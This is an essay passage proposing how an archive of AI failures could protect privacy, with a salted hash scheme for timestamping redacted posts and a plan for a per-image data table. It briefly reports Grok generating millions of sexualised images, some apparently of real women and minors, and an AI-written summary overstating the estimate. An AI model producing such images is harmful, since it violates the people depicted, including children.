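Human-rights archives have long held material that is important as evidence but dangerous to publish. The Syrian Archive saves videos of the war in Syria, many of which platforms have removed, and shows the public only part of its collection. A UN body set up in 2016 to collect evidence of crimes in Syria shares it with prosecutors and courts but not the public. International criminal tribunals publish transcripts with protected witnesses' names removed and keep the full versions confidential.

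An archive of AI failures could work the same way. It could keep the full recording of a post encrypted, let approved researchers read it under a confidentiality agreement, and publish a version without private names. It would log every visit and give the people concerned a way to object. Illegal images of children would stay with the police or another authorised body.

Removing a name changes the file's hash, but the researcher can get round this by splitting the text into parts before getting a timestamp. Suppose that $p_1$ is the text before the name, $p_2$ is the name and $p_3$ is the text after it. The researcher adds a different random string, $r$, to each part and computes

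$$h = H\big(H(r_1 \,\|\, p_1) \,\|\, H(r_2 \,\|\, p_2) \,\|\, H(r_3 \,\|\, p_3)\big)$$

They have $h$ timestamped. Later they publish the first and third parts with their random strings, but only the hash of the second. Anyone can recompute $h$ and confirm that the published words haven't changed since the timestamp. If the second part had been hashed without a random string, a reader could hash likely names until one matched. The method protects the name only if the rest of the post doesn't identify the person.

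Descriptions are the safest substitute for images, but errors in them are hard to correct. The AI-written summary in the OECD's *Grok AI Generated Millions of Non-Consensual Sexualized Images, Including Minors* (2026) calls all 3 million images in CCDH's estimate "non-consensual". CCDH hadn't looked at the requests, so it couldn't tell an altered photo of a real woman from a picture Grok invented.

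A table with one row per image would be more useful than a single total. It could record the date, the clothing, the apparent age group, and whether the request included a photo, without any names or addresses. A reader who thought ordinary swimwear shouldn't count as sexualised could then recalculate CCDH's 65% without seeing the pictures. An approved researcher could check a random selection of the rows for images of adults against the sealed files, while an authorised body checked the rows for images of children.
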